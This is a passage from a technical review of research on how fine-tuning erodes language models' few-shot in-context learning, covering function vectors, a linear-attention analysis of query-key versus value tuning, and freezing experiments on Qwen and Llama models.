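| Llama-2-7B, classification 1 | 54.4 | 27.7 | 44.3 | 53.2 |
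| Llama-2-7B, generation 1 | 54.4 | 30.9 | 41.3 | 49.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, mixed 1 | 54.4 | 37.2 | 47.2 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, classification 1 | 60.6 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, generation 1 | 60.6 | 39.9 | 47.9 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, mixed 1 | 60.6 | 47.8 | 53.6 | 52.6 |

Guided training does better in five of the six rows. The paper's figures for one of them conflict. For Llama-2-7B-chat on the first generation sequence, the main results imply 56.2, but the comparison with averaging implies 49.9. Guided training also helps when its penalties are added to other methods for reducing forgetting. Across four such methods and four benchmarks, Llama-2-7B-chat gained 17.5 points in 5-shot average and 5.4 in zero-shot average. But some scores fell. The score on the TRACE training tasks dropped by 8.8 points when guided training was combined with elastic weight consolidation, an older method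 that penalises changes to important weights.

The penalties kept the function vectors closer to the originals, raising their similarity from 0.81 to 0.98 and from 0.72 to 0.96 in the two examples on Jiang and colleagues' slides. Both penalties operate on training prompts without demonstrations, yet the largest gains came on 5-shot prompts for tasks outside the training data. That is hard to explain unless the loss of few-shot performance depends on something the penalties protect.

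It is less clear that this something is the function vector. Scaling down the update uses no information about heads or tasks, yet it recovered 62% of the 5-shot loss in the first row of the table, where guided training recovered 96%. It also kept the function vectors closer to their starting point. Any method that keeps the model near its original behaviour will tend to preserve both the vectors and the accuracy. General restraint isn't always enough, though, since elastic weight consolidation, which keeps weights near their earlier values, left the 5-shot average at 38.8 on the same sequence. The baselines don't include the same penalty on ten randomly chosen heads, which would settle the matter. The second penalty also makes the function vector's role harder to isolate, because it ties the output directly to the previous model, whatever the ten heads do.

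### What the tuning could have overwritten

A more basic problem with the claim that tuning does not overwrite old functions is that the experiment applied LoRA only to the attention query and value matrices. The feed-forward blocks, the attention key and output matrices, and the embeddings did not change. If a task's function is stored largely in the feed-forward weights, this tuning could not have overwritten it, and the result could not have contradicted the claim.

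The result is still somewhat informative. The tuning could change the value weights of later heads, which are part of the route that Yang and colleagues traced for injected task vectors. Those changes could have stopped the tuned model from responding to the old vectors, but the gain on HellaSwag suggests that it still responded to some extent. The experiments therefore support the limited claim that, after light tuning of the query and value weights, the rest of the network still responds somewhat to the original function vectors. They don't support the paper's general claim about language models.

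Full fine-tuning can also cause forgetting in other ways. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) locates much of it in the output embeddings, the vectors that turn the final activation into a score for each possible token. It reports that the embeddings of tokens absent from the tuning data shift together, away from where pretraining had left them. Jiang and colleagues' models could not have forgotten in this way. *A Deafening Silence* also found that attention plays a role, at least in instruction tuning. Freezing the attention weights while tuning on KoAlpaca, a Korean instruction dataset, removed 42.7% of the forgetting in a 410-million-parameter model and 30.2% in a 1.4-billion-parameter one. These results don't rule out a large role for the output embeddings, because freezing one group of weights also changes what happens in the others, so the shares for different groups can add up to more than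 100%.

Research on factual recall makes the idea of overshadowing more precise. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it only on new ones. When the new facts overlapped with just one of two old sets, recall of the other set collapsed. It then partly recovered, even though those facts never reappeared in training, before declining slowly and permanently.

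They explain this with a small model of memory in which each fact $i$ has a key

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a component that all facts share, $e_i$ is specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Learning a new fact also moves the stored state $h_a$ of every old fact $a$ whose key resembles the new one. Because all keys contain $\mu$, the old states move together, at a rate of approximately

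$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient on the new facts. When the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, their errors point the same way and this common shift is large. It pushes every prediction towards the new answers, which hides the old facts but leaves their positions relative to one another almost unchanged. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift gets in the way, and its normalisation layer makes training reverse it. Smaller changes to individual facts meanwhile accumulate and cause the lasting loss. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored recall of the old facts.

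If tasks behave like facts in this respect, tuning on five sentiment datasets with few possible answers should produce a large common shift, and subtracting the new task's vector should undo part of it. Subtraction did raise the HellaSwag score on that sequence from 39.5 to 49.1. The connection is a conjecture, since Palit and colleagues studied recall, not learning from demonstrations. Their second process is equally important to the dispute about overwriting, because an old ability can be overshadowed early in tuning and overwritten later. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports the same order of events in small transformers that were pretrained on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on sequences generated without some of its rules. The models soon stopped showing the old behaviour, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated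 only after much longer fine-tuning. Tuning with a rank-8 update for ten passes over 1,000 examples may have ended before that second stage.

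## Which attention weights carry the damage: an exact analysis of a linear attention model

Jiang and colleagues used LoRA to tune the query and value matrices together, so their results can't show whether few-shot accuracy fell because the heads attended to the wrong tokens or because they read the wrong information from the right ones. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, separated these two causes in a model with one attention layer, simple enough for them to calculate its best weights and its errors exactly. In that model, tuning every weight to answer without demonstrations destroys the query-key weights that compare the query with the demonstrations. Tuning only the value weights preserves the comparison but gives up some zero-shot accuracy. The argument depends partly on features of linear attention that ordinary transformers don't have,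 and the results on a real language model only partly agree with it.

### The model and its task

Each task is a linear regression. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and its answer is

$$y=\theta^\top x+e$$

where $\theta$ holds the $d$ coefficients of the task and $e$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. (The paper calls $\theta$ a task vector, but it describes the data and is not an activation.) A demonstration is a pair $(x_i,y_i)$. From $n$ demonstrations that share the same coefficients, the model has to predict the answer to a new query $x$.

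The prompt is a matrix with one column per demonstration and a last column for the query, which has a zero where the answer belongs:

$$Z=\begin{bmatrix}1&\cdots&1&1\\x_1&\cdots&x_n&x\\y_1&\cdots&y_n&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The attention layer computes

$$f(Z)=Z+\frac{1}{n+1}\,V Z Z^\top Q Z$$

and the bottom-right entry of the result is the prediction. $Q$ merges the query and key matrices, and $V$ is the value matrix. This is ordinary attention except that dividing by the number of columns replaces the softmax.

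Most entries of $V$ and $Q$ either never reach the prediction or are zero in every solution below. Four parts remain: a number $q$ and a $d\times d$ block $Q_{11}$ from the query-key matrix, and a vector $v$ and a number $w$ from the last row of the value matrix. Multiplying out the matrices gives

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\underbrace{(v^\top x_i+w\,y_i)}_{\text{value}}\;\underbrace{(q+x_i^\top Q_{11}\,x)}_{\text{score}}$$

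The sum includes the query's own column, where $x_{n+1}=x$ and $y_{n+1}=0$. The score sets each column's weight in the sum, and the value is what the head reads from that column.

### How the pretrained model uses demonstrations

Lee and colleagues treat pretraining as minimising the squared error on prompts with $m$ demonstrations, averaged over tasks with random coefficients centred on zero. When $m$ is very large, the best weights are $v=0$, $q=0$, $w=1$ and $Q_{11}=\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance. The prediction becomes

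$$\hat y=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,\bigl(x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x\bigr)$$

Each demonstration's answer is therefore weighted in proportion to how well its input matches the query, and the weight is negative if the input and the query point in opposite directions. This is a graded form of the matching that induction heads do with their query-key weights.

With many demonstrations, the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches $\Sigma\theta$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ cancels the covariance and leaves $\theta^\top x$, the correct answer without noise. For example, if the input is a single number with variance 1 and the rule is $y=2x$, the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches 2, and the model multiplies the query by 2.

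Without demonstrations, the input contains only the query's column. Its answer entry is zero, so the model predicts zero for every query. This is the best possible guess when the task's coefficients are equally likely to be positive or negative. The squared error is $\sigma^2+\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$, the variance of the noise plus the variance of the signal (the noise-free answer).

In the main worked case, $d=5$, the noise variance is 0.1, and the signal is 1. The pretrained model's error is 1.1 with no demonstrations and approaches 0.1 as the number of demonstrations grows. No predictor can do better than 0.1, because the noise is random.

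A few demonstrations make this model worse. They help only when

$$n\ \ge\ d\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}\right)-1$$

which here means at least five. With one demonstration, the error is 1.975, well above the 1.1 for always predicting zero. Language models often benefit from a single demonstration, so the analysis is a better guide to what happens with many demonstrations than to what happens with one or two.

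### Why tuning every weight removes the matching

Fine-tuning uses one fixed set of coefficients, $\theta_0$, and prompts without demonstrations. The prediction then consists of the query's own term:

$$\hat y=(v^\top x)\,(q+x^\top Q_{11}\,x)$$

The target is $\theta_0^\top x$ plus noise. The prediction has a linear part, $q\,v^\top x$, and a cubic part, $(v^\top x)(x^\top Q_{11}x)$. Doubling the query $x$ doubles the linear part but multiplies the cubic part by eight, so the prediction can equal $\theta_0^\top x$ for every query only if the linear part equals $\theta_0^\top x$ and the cubic part is zero. Since $v$ can't be zero, $x^\top Q_{11}x$ must be zero for every $x$.

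The pretrained $Q_{11}=\Sigma^{-1}$ fails this condition for every query, because $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ is positive whenever $x$ isn't zero. An antisymmetric matrix, whose mirrored entries have opposite signs, would satisfy it. But the gradient of the zero-shot loss with respect to $Q_{11}$ is always symmetric, as is $\Sigma^{-1}$, so ordinary gradient descent can't produce an antisymmetric matrix. The exact solution open to it is

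$$v=c\,\theta_0,\qquad q=\frac1c,\qquad Q_{11}=0$$

for some positive number $c$. The value weights now hold the trained coefficients, and the part of the query-key weights that compared inputs is gone.

The zero-shot error on the trained task falls from 1.1 to 0.1. With demonstrations in the prompt, however, the same weights (with $w=1$) give

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{n+1}\left[\theta_0^\top x+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\theta_0^\top x_i+\frac{y_i}{c}\right)\right]$$

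Every column now has the same score, $1/c$, whatever the query. The model divides the correct answer, $\theta_0^\top x$, by $n+1$ and adds an average over demonstrations that does not depend on the query. As the number of demonstrations grows, that average tends to zero and so does the prediction. The error rises to 1.1, the same as the pretrained model's error with no demonstrations.

This happens even when the demonstrations come from the trained task, which the model performs perfectly without them. Unfamiliar tasks therefore don't explain the loss in this model. Demonstrations also hurt Llama-2-7B-chat after fine-tuning on Jiang and colleagues' sentiment sequence, though on tasks outside the tuning data.

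### Freezing the query-key weights

If $Q$ keeps its pretrained value, the zero-shot prediction is $(v^\top x)(x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x)$. The second factor is the query's squared length, measured relative to how much inputs usually vary. It differs from query to query, and no choice of $v$ can cancel it. The best compromise is

$$v=\frac{\theta_0}{d+4}$$

With five input numbers ($d = 5$), the model predicts the correct answer multiplied by one ninth of the query's squared length. The prediction is therefore too small for short queries and too large for long ones. This adds an error of $2/(d+4)$ of the signal to the noise. The total error is 0.322, much lower than the pretrained model's 1.1 but higher than the 0.1 from tuning all the weights.

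In return, the model can still compare inputs. With many demonstrations of a task with coefficients $\theta$, its prediction approaches

$$\left(w\,\theta+\frac{\theta_0}{d+4}\right)^{\!\top}x$$

The demonstrations contribute $w\theta$, and the tuned value weights add a fixed shift towards the trained coefficients. If $w=1$, the error approaches $0.1+1/81$, or about 0.112, on every task. The table compares the solutions, using the coefficients $-\theta_0$ as the task most unlike the trained one.

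| Weights | Zero-shot, $\theta_0$ | Many demonstrations, $\theta_0$ | Many demonstrations, $-\theta_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All tuned | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Only values tuned, $w=1$ | 0.322 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Only values tuned, $w=8/9$ | 0.322 | 0.1 | 0.149 |

Two figure captions in the paper are inconsistent with its formulas. One gives the few-shot limit after tuning everything as 1, which omits the noise, and the other gives the zero-shot error after value-only tuning as 3.1.

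If real models lose few-shot accuracy in the same way, fine-tuning should change where heads attend, and the prefix-matching scores of induction heads should fall.

### Adding demonstrations to the training

The zero-shot loss doesn't constrain $w$, because $w$ multiplies the query's answer entry, which is zero. Gradient descent on that loss alone leaves $w$ at its pretrained value. Lee and colleagues therefore chose $w$ using an auxiliary few-shot loss, which is the error on prompts that contain demonstrations of the trained task.

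With many demonstrations of $\theta_0$, the demonstrations contribute $w\theta_0$ and the tuned weights add another $\theta_0/9$. The two sum to $\theta_0$ when $w=8/9$, which removes the last bit of excess error on the trained task. Now suppose that the demonstrations have coefficients $-\theta_0$. The contributions partly cancel, so the model needs a larger weight on the demonstrations, $w=10/9$, to get the answer right. With $w=8/9$, it recovers only seven ninths of the true coefficients, and the error is 0.149. (One theorem in the paper gives $8/9$ as the limit for every task, but its formula for finite $n$ gives that limit only for the trained one and others with the same overlap.)

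The cost depends on how different the new task is. For two tasks with equal signal, let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity of their coefficients, adjusted for the covariance. In the worked case with 20 demonstrations, using the best $w$ for the trained task on the other one adds an error of about

$$0.023\,(1-\rho)^2$$

compared with using the best $w$ for that other task. This is zero for identical coefficients, 0.023 for unrelated ones and 0.092 for opposite ones.

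Lee and colleagues tested the theory by training linear attention models with 20 demonstrations per prompt, and the measured errors followed the calculated curves. With such short prompts, pretraining settles at $w\approx0.77$ instead of 1, and the formulas give a 20-shot error of about 0.35 for the pretrained model. After value-only tuning, the error is 0.34 on the trained task and 0.40 on its opposite. With the auxiliary loss, these become 0.32 and 0.46, so the error rises more on the opposite task than it falls on the trained one. The fully tuned model matched the solution with $c=0.52$, which has a 20-shot error of 1.41 on the trained task.

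The auxiliary few-shot loss can also restore few-shot performance when all the weights are tuned. In the experiments, tuning all the weights on both losses gave low error on the trained task, but the few-shot error on the opposite task was higher than after value-only tuning. The two losses pull the query-key weights in opposite directions. From the exact zero-shot optimum (with $c=1$ and unit covariance), one gradient step on the few-shot loss changes only $Q_{11}$, moving it back towards the pretrained matrix, and this raises the zero-shot error. For this reason, Lee and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the few-shot loss to zero during training.

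In their conference poster, Lee and colleagues use these results to recommend value-only tuning for keeping in-context learning in general, and the auxiliary loss for keeping it within the trained domain.

### How much depends on linear attention

The step that forces $Q_{11}$ to zero wouldn't work if the same model used softmax attention. A query alone in its prompt can attend only to itself, and softmax weights sum to one, so its attention weight would be one whatever the query-key weights were. The prediction would be $v^\top x$, and setting $v=\theta_0$ would make it exactly right without changing $Q_{11}$. The zero-shot loss would have no gradient on the query-key weights, so any harm to few-shot predictions would come from the value weights, which would add the trained answer for whichever inputs the query attended to.

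Real zero-shot prompts have many tokens, so fine-tuning a language model does change its query-key weights. In the linear model, these weights change to cancel the squared length of the query, but that isn't why they change in a language model. The analysis shows exactly how a zero-shot objective can destroy matching in one architecture. It gives no general reason to expect this in a transformer with softmax attention.

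The conflict between the two kinds of prompt also depends on having a single head. With two heads, one could keep $Q_{11}=\Sigma^{-1}$ and $w=1$ and do the matching. The other could use $v=\theta_0$ and $q=1$ to give the trained answer when there are no demonstrations, and its contribution would average out to zero when there are many. Such a model would have the lowest possible error, 0.1, both on zero-shot prompts for the trained task and in the limit of many demonstrations for any task.

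Lee and colleagues trained models with two heads and separate query-key weights, and report the same qualitative pattern as with one head. So these weights exist, but training on the zero-shot loss didn't reach them. A large language model has far more heads, as well as feed-forward blocks, to store a new task in. If its matching heads are damaged anyway, lack of room is unlikely to be the cause, and the path that training takes matters more.

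The theory describes the weights at the optimum, so it mostly leaves out that path. In the linear model, the gradient on $q$ and $Q_{11}$ is proportional to $v$, which is zero after pretraining, so the value weights must move before the query-key weights can. Stopping the tuning early could therefore leave most of the matching in place even if no weights are frozen. The path also determines $c$. With 20 demonstrations, the error on the trained task would be 1.19 at $c=1$, and it is 1.41 at the value of $c$ that training reached.

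In *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting* (2025), Sungyoon Lee studies how two abilities, recognising a familiar task and learning a new one from the prompt, appear and disappear during the pretraining of a similar one-layer linear model. A similar analysis of fine-tuning could predict how much matching is left after a given number of steps, which is closer to what experimenters measure.

### The test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct

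Lee and colleagues also tuned a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The training prompts had no demonstrations, and the target answers included reasoning written by another model. They used LoRA at rank 128 for five passes over the data, and for each method chose the learning rate that gave the best zero-shot score on humanities. They then tested the models with zero and seven demonstrations. The scores are percentages.

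| Weights tuned | Humanities, zero-shot | Humanities, 7-shot | STEM, zero-shot | STEM, 7-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.62 | 70.13 | 70.69 | 71.77 |
| Query, key and value | 69.30 | 66.06 | 68.27 | 66.72 |
| Query only | 66.05 | 68.57 | 67.42 | 71.17 |
| Key only | 66.42 | 69.06 | 70.76 | 74.07 |
| Value only | 70.21 | 67.75 | 65.22 | 71.35 |
| Value only, with few-shot loss | 69.62 | 68.36 | 52.25 | 65.29 |

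The 7-shot STEM scores fit the theory best. Tuning the query, key and value weights together lowered the score by 5.05 points, while tuning only the value weights lowered it by 0.42. Value-only tuning also raised the zero-shot humanities score slightly more than tuning all three did, so learning less can't alone explain why it preserved few-shot accuracy.

On humanities, value-only tuning gave only partial protection. It lowered the 7-shot score by 2.38 points, more than half of the 4.07 lost by tuning all three. It also reversed the effect of demonstrations. Seven demonstrations raised the base model's humanities score by 6.51 points, but lowered the score by 2.46 after value-only tuning. The theory predicts that demonstrations will still help, since the error in the worked case falls from 0.322 to 0.112. The paper's main text says that value-only tuning preserves few-shot accuracy, which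 is fair for STEM but too strong for humanities.

Tuning only the query weights lost 1.55 points on 7-shot humanities and tuning only the key weights lost 1.06, both less than tuning only the value weights. But these two runs also gained far less on zero-shot humanities, 2.44 and 2.81 points compared with 6.59 for the value-only run. Their smaller losses therefore don't necessarily contradict the claim that query-key changes cause the damage.

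The linear model suggests why. With $v=0$, the zero-shot prediction is zero whatever the query-key weights are, so training them alone gives no gradient. The damage requires both sets of weights to change, because the query-key weights receive a gradient only once the value weights have begun to store the new task. On STEM, the combined run lost 5.05 points, while the key-only run gained 2.30 and the other two separate runs lost about half a point each, which fits an interaction between the weights. On humanities, the three separate losses add up to 4.99 points, slightly more than the combined run lost, so there is no sign of an interaction.

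Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. If the 1,000 test questions were split evenly over the exam's four subject groups, a score near 70% in one group would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. The paper's standard errors, mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, reflect only three evaluations on the same questions. Comparisons between models are somewhat less uncertain than single scores because all the models answered the same questions. Even so, the humanities gap of 1.69 points between value-only and joint tuning is weak evidence, while the 4.63-point gap on STEM is more convincing.

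The auxiliary loss behaved roughly as predicted. It raised the 7-shot humanities score from 67.75 to 68.36, still below the base model's 70.13. In the social sciences, which are closer to the training questions than STEM is, it raised the 7-shot score from 72.86 to 75.56. It lowered the 7-shot STEM score from 71.35 to 65.29.

The theory does not predict the largest change in the table. Zero-shot STEM accuracy was 65.22 after value-only tuning, but fell to 52.25 when the auxiliary loss was added. In the linear model, the auxiliary loss changes only $w$, which has no effect on zero-shot predictions for any task. In Qwen, the same loss acts on value matrices in many layers, and evidently did much more than change the weight given to demonstrations.

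The two models also start from different places. The pretrained linear model can do nothing without demonstrations, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned and answered 63.62% of the humanities questions zero-shot, so its matching heads may have changed before the experiment began. Lee and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing a task the model was unlikely to have practised, estimating which of four ranges contains the number of words in an MMLU question. The base model scored 26.67% zero-shot, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With seven demonstrations, the model scored 47.76% after value-only tuning and 46.57% after full tuning. The difference is in the expected direction, but the paper acknowledges that it is too small to be conclusive.

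### Restoring or freezing attention weights in other models

A more direct test would be to tune all the weights, put back only the original query and key matrices, and see whether few-shot accuracy returns. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for a related ability, that of finding a planted piece of information in a very long text. They used models that combine linear attention with other layers, and tuned them on worked reasoning. They report that this tuning lowered the nine-billion-parameter HypeNet's accuracy on one retrieval test from 67.2% to 9.4%. In the five-billion-parameter version, putting back the old query and key weights raised accuracy on a different retrieval test from 65.4% to 76.4%, and reasoning performance remained strong.

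That is causal evidence that changed query-key weights can hide information that the rest of the model can still use. But it concerns recall, and a model can find a planted sentence without being able to infer a task from demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues also propose a different cause, gradients that favour short-range patterns in the reasoning text. In Lee and colleagues' model, the matching disappears because the training prompts contain nothing to match. Repeating the swap in the jointly tuned Qwen model and rerunning the 7-shot test would show whether the result carries over to few-shot accuracy.

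Work on factual knowledge is a reason for caution in attributing the damage to any one group of weights. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of facts it could already recall and new facts it couldn't, then tested it on other facts it could recall before training. Training all the weights left accuracy on the test facts at 78.0%. Training only the attention weights left it at 93.1%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. When the training data contained only facts the model could already recall, training all the weights left accuracy at 95.8%.

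Forgetting in that experiment increased with the amount of new content the model learned, and freezing weights helped mainly by preventing the model from learning any. This could also explain the small few-shot losses after query-only and key-only tuning in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the zero-shot gains were small too. It can't explain the STEM advantage of value-only tuning, because value-only tuning improved zero-shot humanities accuracy at least as much as joint tuning did.

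## Freezing attention or feed-forward layers in Llama-2-7B

He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, froze larger groups of weights than Lee and colleagues did. They instruction-tuned three copies of the base Llama-2-7B, one with the attention weights frozen, one with the feed-forward blocks frozen, and one with everything trainable. They then measured how much each model's attention and answers change when the demonstrations change. Attention stayed about as responsive as before in all three models. The answers became clearly less dependent on the demonstrations only in the fully trained model, and the attention measure did not detect that loss. He and Hu emphasise a fourth model, which they trained to maximise the attention measure, but that experiment is harder to interpret than they suggest.

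### Two measures of sensitivity to demonstrations

Both measures compare a prompt that contains four correct demonstrations with a copy that shuffles the answers among them. For the fruit prompt, the copy would pair "Apple" with "Green" and "Lime" with "Red". At the last token, each head has a row of attention weights that sum to one. If $p$ is a head's row on the correct prompt and $q$ its row on the shuffled copy, their distance is

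$$\lVert p-q\rVert_2=\sqrt{\lVert p\rVert^2+\lVert q\rVert^2-2\,p\cdot q}$$

He and Hu average this over many prompt pairs and all heads in layers 8 to 16, and call the result in-context sensitivity. The base model scores 0.516.

The highest possible score is $\sqrt2$, about 1.414. The terms $\lVert p\rVert^2$ and $\lVert q\rVert^2$ are each at most 1, and they reach 1 only when the head puts all its attention on a single token. The product $p\cdot q$ is zero only when no position receives attention in both rows. A model would therefore reach the maximum only if every head attended to exactly one token in each prompt, at a different position in each.

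The score depends on how sharp the attention is as well as how much it moves. If two rows each spread evenly over 50 tokens and share none, they are only $\sqrt{2/50}=0.2$ apart, even though the head has moved all of its attention.

A model with a score of zero can also learn well from demonstrations. In Lee and colleagues' linear model, the attention scores depend only on the inputs, so shuffling the answers changes what the head retrieves but not how much it attends to each demonstration. A head in a real model could behave in much the same way if it finds the demonstration most similar to the query and retrieves its answer. So a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost any of its ability to learn from demonstrations.

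The behavioural measure is the model's accuracy on the correct prompts minus its accuracy on the shuffled ones. He and Hu computed this gap on held-out multiple-choice questions and on a random-label test of 480 two-way classification problems. The random-label test uses the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", so that only the demonstrations can supply the answer. On this test, the base model scored 66.9% with correct demonstrations and 36.3% with swapped labels, a gap of 0.306. It scored 49.2% with no demonstrations.

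Because there are only two labels, an answer that is wrong under the original labelling is right under the swapped one. A gap of $g$ therefore means that the model's answers agree with its demonstrations $(1+g)/2$ of the time. For the base model this is 65.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The three ordinary runs

Each run lasted 5,000 steps on the same instruction data. The table includes the fourth model for comparison.

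| Model | Attention sensitivity | Random-label gap (95% interval) | Question-answering gap | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.516 | 0.306 (0.231 to 0.379) | not given | 0.371 |
| Attention frozen | 0.492 | 0.302 (0.235 to 0.371) | 0.025 | 0.338 |
| Feed-forward frozen | 0.482 | 0.275 (0.206 to 0.346) | 0.005 | 0.342 |
| Everything trained | 0.500 | 0.188 (0.115 to 0.260) | 0.035 | 0.375 |
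| Everything trained, sensitivity maximised | 1.413 | 0.352 (0.292 to 0.413) | −0.010 | 0.279 |

Of the three ordinary runs, the fully trained model has the attention score closest to the base model's, but it lost the most on the random-label test. Its answers agreed with the demonstrations 59.4% of the time, down from 65.3%. The attention score therefore doesn't show which of these runs best preserved performance on this test.

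The confidence intervals of the base model and the fully trained model overlap between 0.231 and 0.260, but this doesn't show that the two gaps are equal, a common misreading that *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* warns against. The gaps differ by 0.118, which is about 2.2 standard errors if the two estimates are independent (the standard error is then about 0.053). Comparing the models problem by problem would probably give a more precise estimate. The fully trained model also differs from the frozen-attention model by about 2.2 standard errors, and from the frozen-feed-forward model by 1.7. The two frozen models differ from each other by only half a standard error, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of freezing protects more.

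These intervals reflect only the choice of test problems, not variation between training runs, because He and Hu trained each of these models once. The base model's gap also depended heavily on the labels. It was 0.537 with "X" and "Y" in place of "A" and "B", and 0.304 with "foo" and "bar". He and Hu tested the tuned models only with "A" and "B". If instruction tuning made the model favour one of those letters, the gap would shrink even if the model still inferred the task as well as before.

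Even if the loss is real, it may not require changes in both the attention layers and the feed-forward blocks. Freezing either kept the gap close to the base model's, but a layer's behavior can change even when its weights are frozen. By step 100, all three models' attention scores had fallen to about 0.47, including that of the model whose attention weights were frozen. Both frozen runs also trained the layer norms, which rescale each layer's input, and the output head, which holds the output embeddings.

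The frozen models may also have lost less because they learned less. He and Hu don't report how well any of the models learned the instruction data. In all three, calibration error on MMLU, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.15 at step 100 to more than 0.4 at the end. This shows that all three changed, but not whether they learned equally well.

Kaplan and colleagues also tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples and measured both learning and forgetting. Training only the attention weights raised the model's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 38.8% to 47.2%, compared with 50.5% from training all the weights. Accuracy on facts the model already got right ended 0.9 points below its peak with attention-only training and 7.4 points below with full training. On this kind of data, freezing the feed-forward blocks can keep most of the gain from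 full training with much less forgetting.

In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in models that handle images and text. They trained the models on five skills in turn and tested them on eight other benchmarks.

| Weights trained | Gain on new skills (points) | Loss on other benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | 31.8 | 23.3 |
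| Attention only | 24.9 | 0.6 |
| Feed-forward blocks, except the output matrix | 30.5 | 2.1 |

The last row suggests that the feed-forward block is too coarse a unit, because most of the forgetting disappeared when Zhu and colleagues froze only the matrix through which each block writes to the residual stream. They attribute the forgetting largely to a general bias in the output. After training on counting, for instance, a model became more likely to produce numbers even when describing a picture. Neither of these papers tested few-shot learning, so their results can't explain the fully trained Llama model's smaller random-label gap. Applying Zhou and colleagues' weight swap to that model's attention layers would be a more direct test.

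He and Hu describe an earlier pilot in which full fine-tuning lowered the attention score from 0.516 to about 0.20. The controlled runs produced no such collapse, but the pilot used a specialised instruction dataset instead of a broad mixture, and its peak learning rate was five times as high. Because both changed at once, the drop cannot be attributed to either one, and He and Hu exclude the pilot from their quantitative comparisons for this reason. They report no behavioural result for it, and a score of 0.20 could mean that the heads had stopped responding to the demonstrations or that their attention had become more diffuse.

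### Training a model to maximise the score

In the fourth run, He and Hu trained all the weights and subtracted 0.05 times the attention score from the usual loss, so that training would raise the score. They computed this term on 500 prompt pairs and evaluated the model on 500 others, after restarting the run because their first attempt had used the same pairs for both. The score rose to 1.413, almost the maximum, while the question-answering gap stayed near zero and MMLU accuracy fell from 0.371 to 0.279, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

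The heads' attention became much sharper, with the average weight on a head's most-attended token rising from 0.18 to 0.94. That token was the same in the correct and shuffled prompts 61% of the time in the base model, but only 4% of the time after training. The share of heads that attended most to an answer label in the correct prompt fell from 58% to 26%. After training, another 31% attended most to punctuation or formatting, and 41% to other words in the demonstrations.

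The distance allows this because, like the prefix-matching score, it doesn't depend on the content of the tokens the head attends to. In the fruit prompt, suppose a head attends only to the first comma when the demonstrations are correct and only to the second when the answers are shuffled. Its distance is $\sqrt2$, the same as for a head that attends only to "Red" in one prompt and only to "Apple" in the other. Training on the score therefore doesn't favor attention to tokens that help the model answer. He and Hu use this to give a short proof that some models with the maximum score have no accuracy gap, provided the prompt contains tokens whose values carry no information about the answer.

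Ordinary language models already contain heads that attend strongly to a token but read little from it. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that 92.5% of the heads in Llama-2-7B, and 92.9% in the chat version, give the first token of a text more than 30% of their attention on average. The pattern therefore survives instruction tuning almost unchanged. The first token's value vector is unusually small, so attending to it adds little to the head's output. Gu and colleagues conclude that the first token absorbs attention the head doesn't need elsewhere.

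MMLU accuracy might also have fallen because He and Hu's extra loss forced heads to attend less to the first token. That token is normally the same in the correct and shuffled prompts, so attention to it can only lower the score, and a model near the maximum must have almost stopped attending to it. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that removing the initial tokens from a model's attention badly damages its language modelling. The extra loss covered only layers 8 to 16, but its effect spread further, with the score in layers 20 to 28 reaching 1.396.

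However, the kind of token a head attends to only roughly indicates what information the head receives. By the middle layers, a token's vector contains information from its surroundings as well as its own identity. Li and colleagues, for example, could decode the task from tokens throughout the prompt. A head that attends to a comma might therefore still pick up information about a nearby label, so the drop from 58% to 26% doesn't by itself show that the heads lost access to the answers.

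An attention objective can improve few-shot accuracy if it specifies which tokens are useful. Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, used the loss

$$L=A\sum_{i\in\text{wrong}}\alpha_i+B\sum_{i\in\text{right}}(1-\alpha_i)$$

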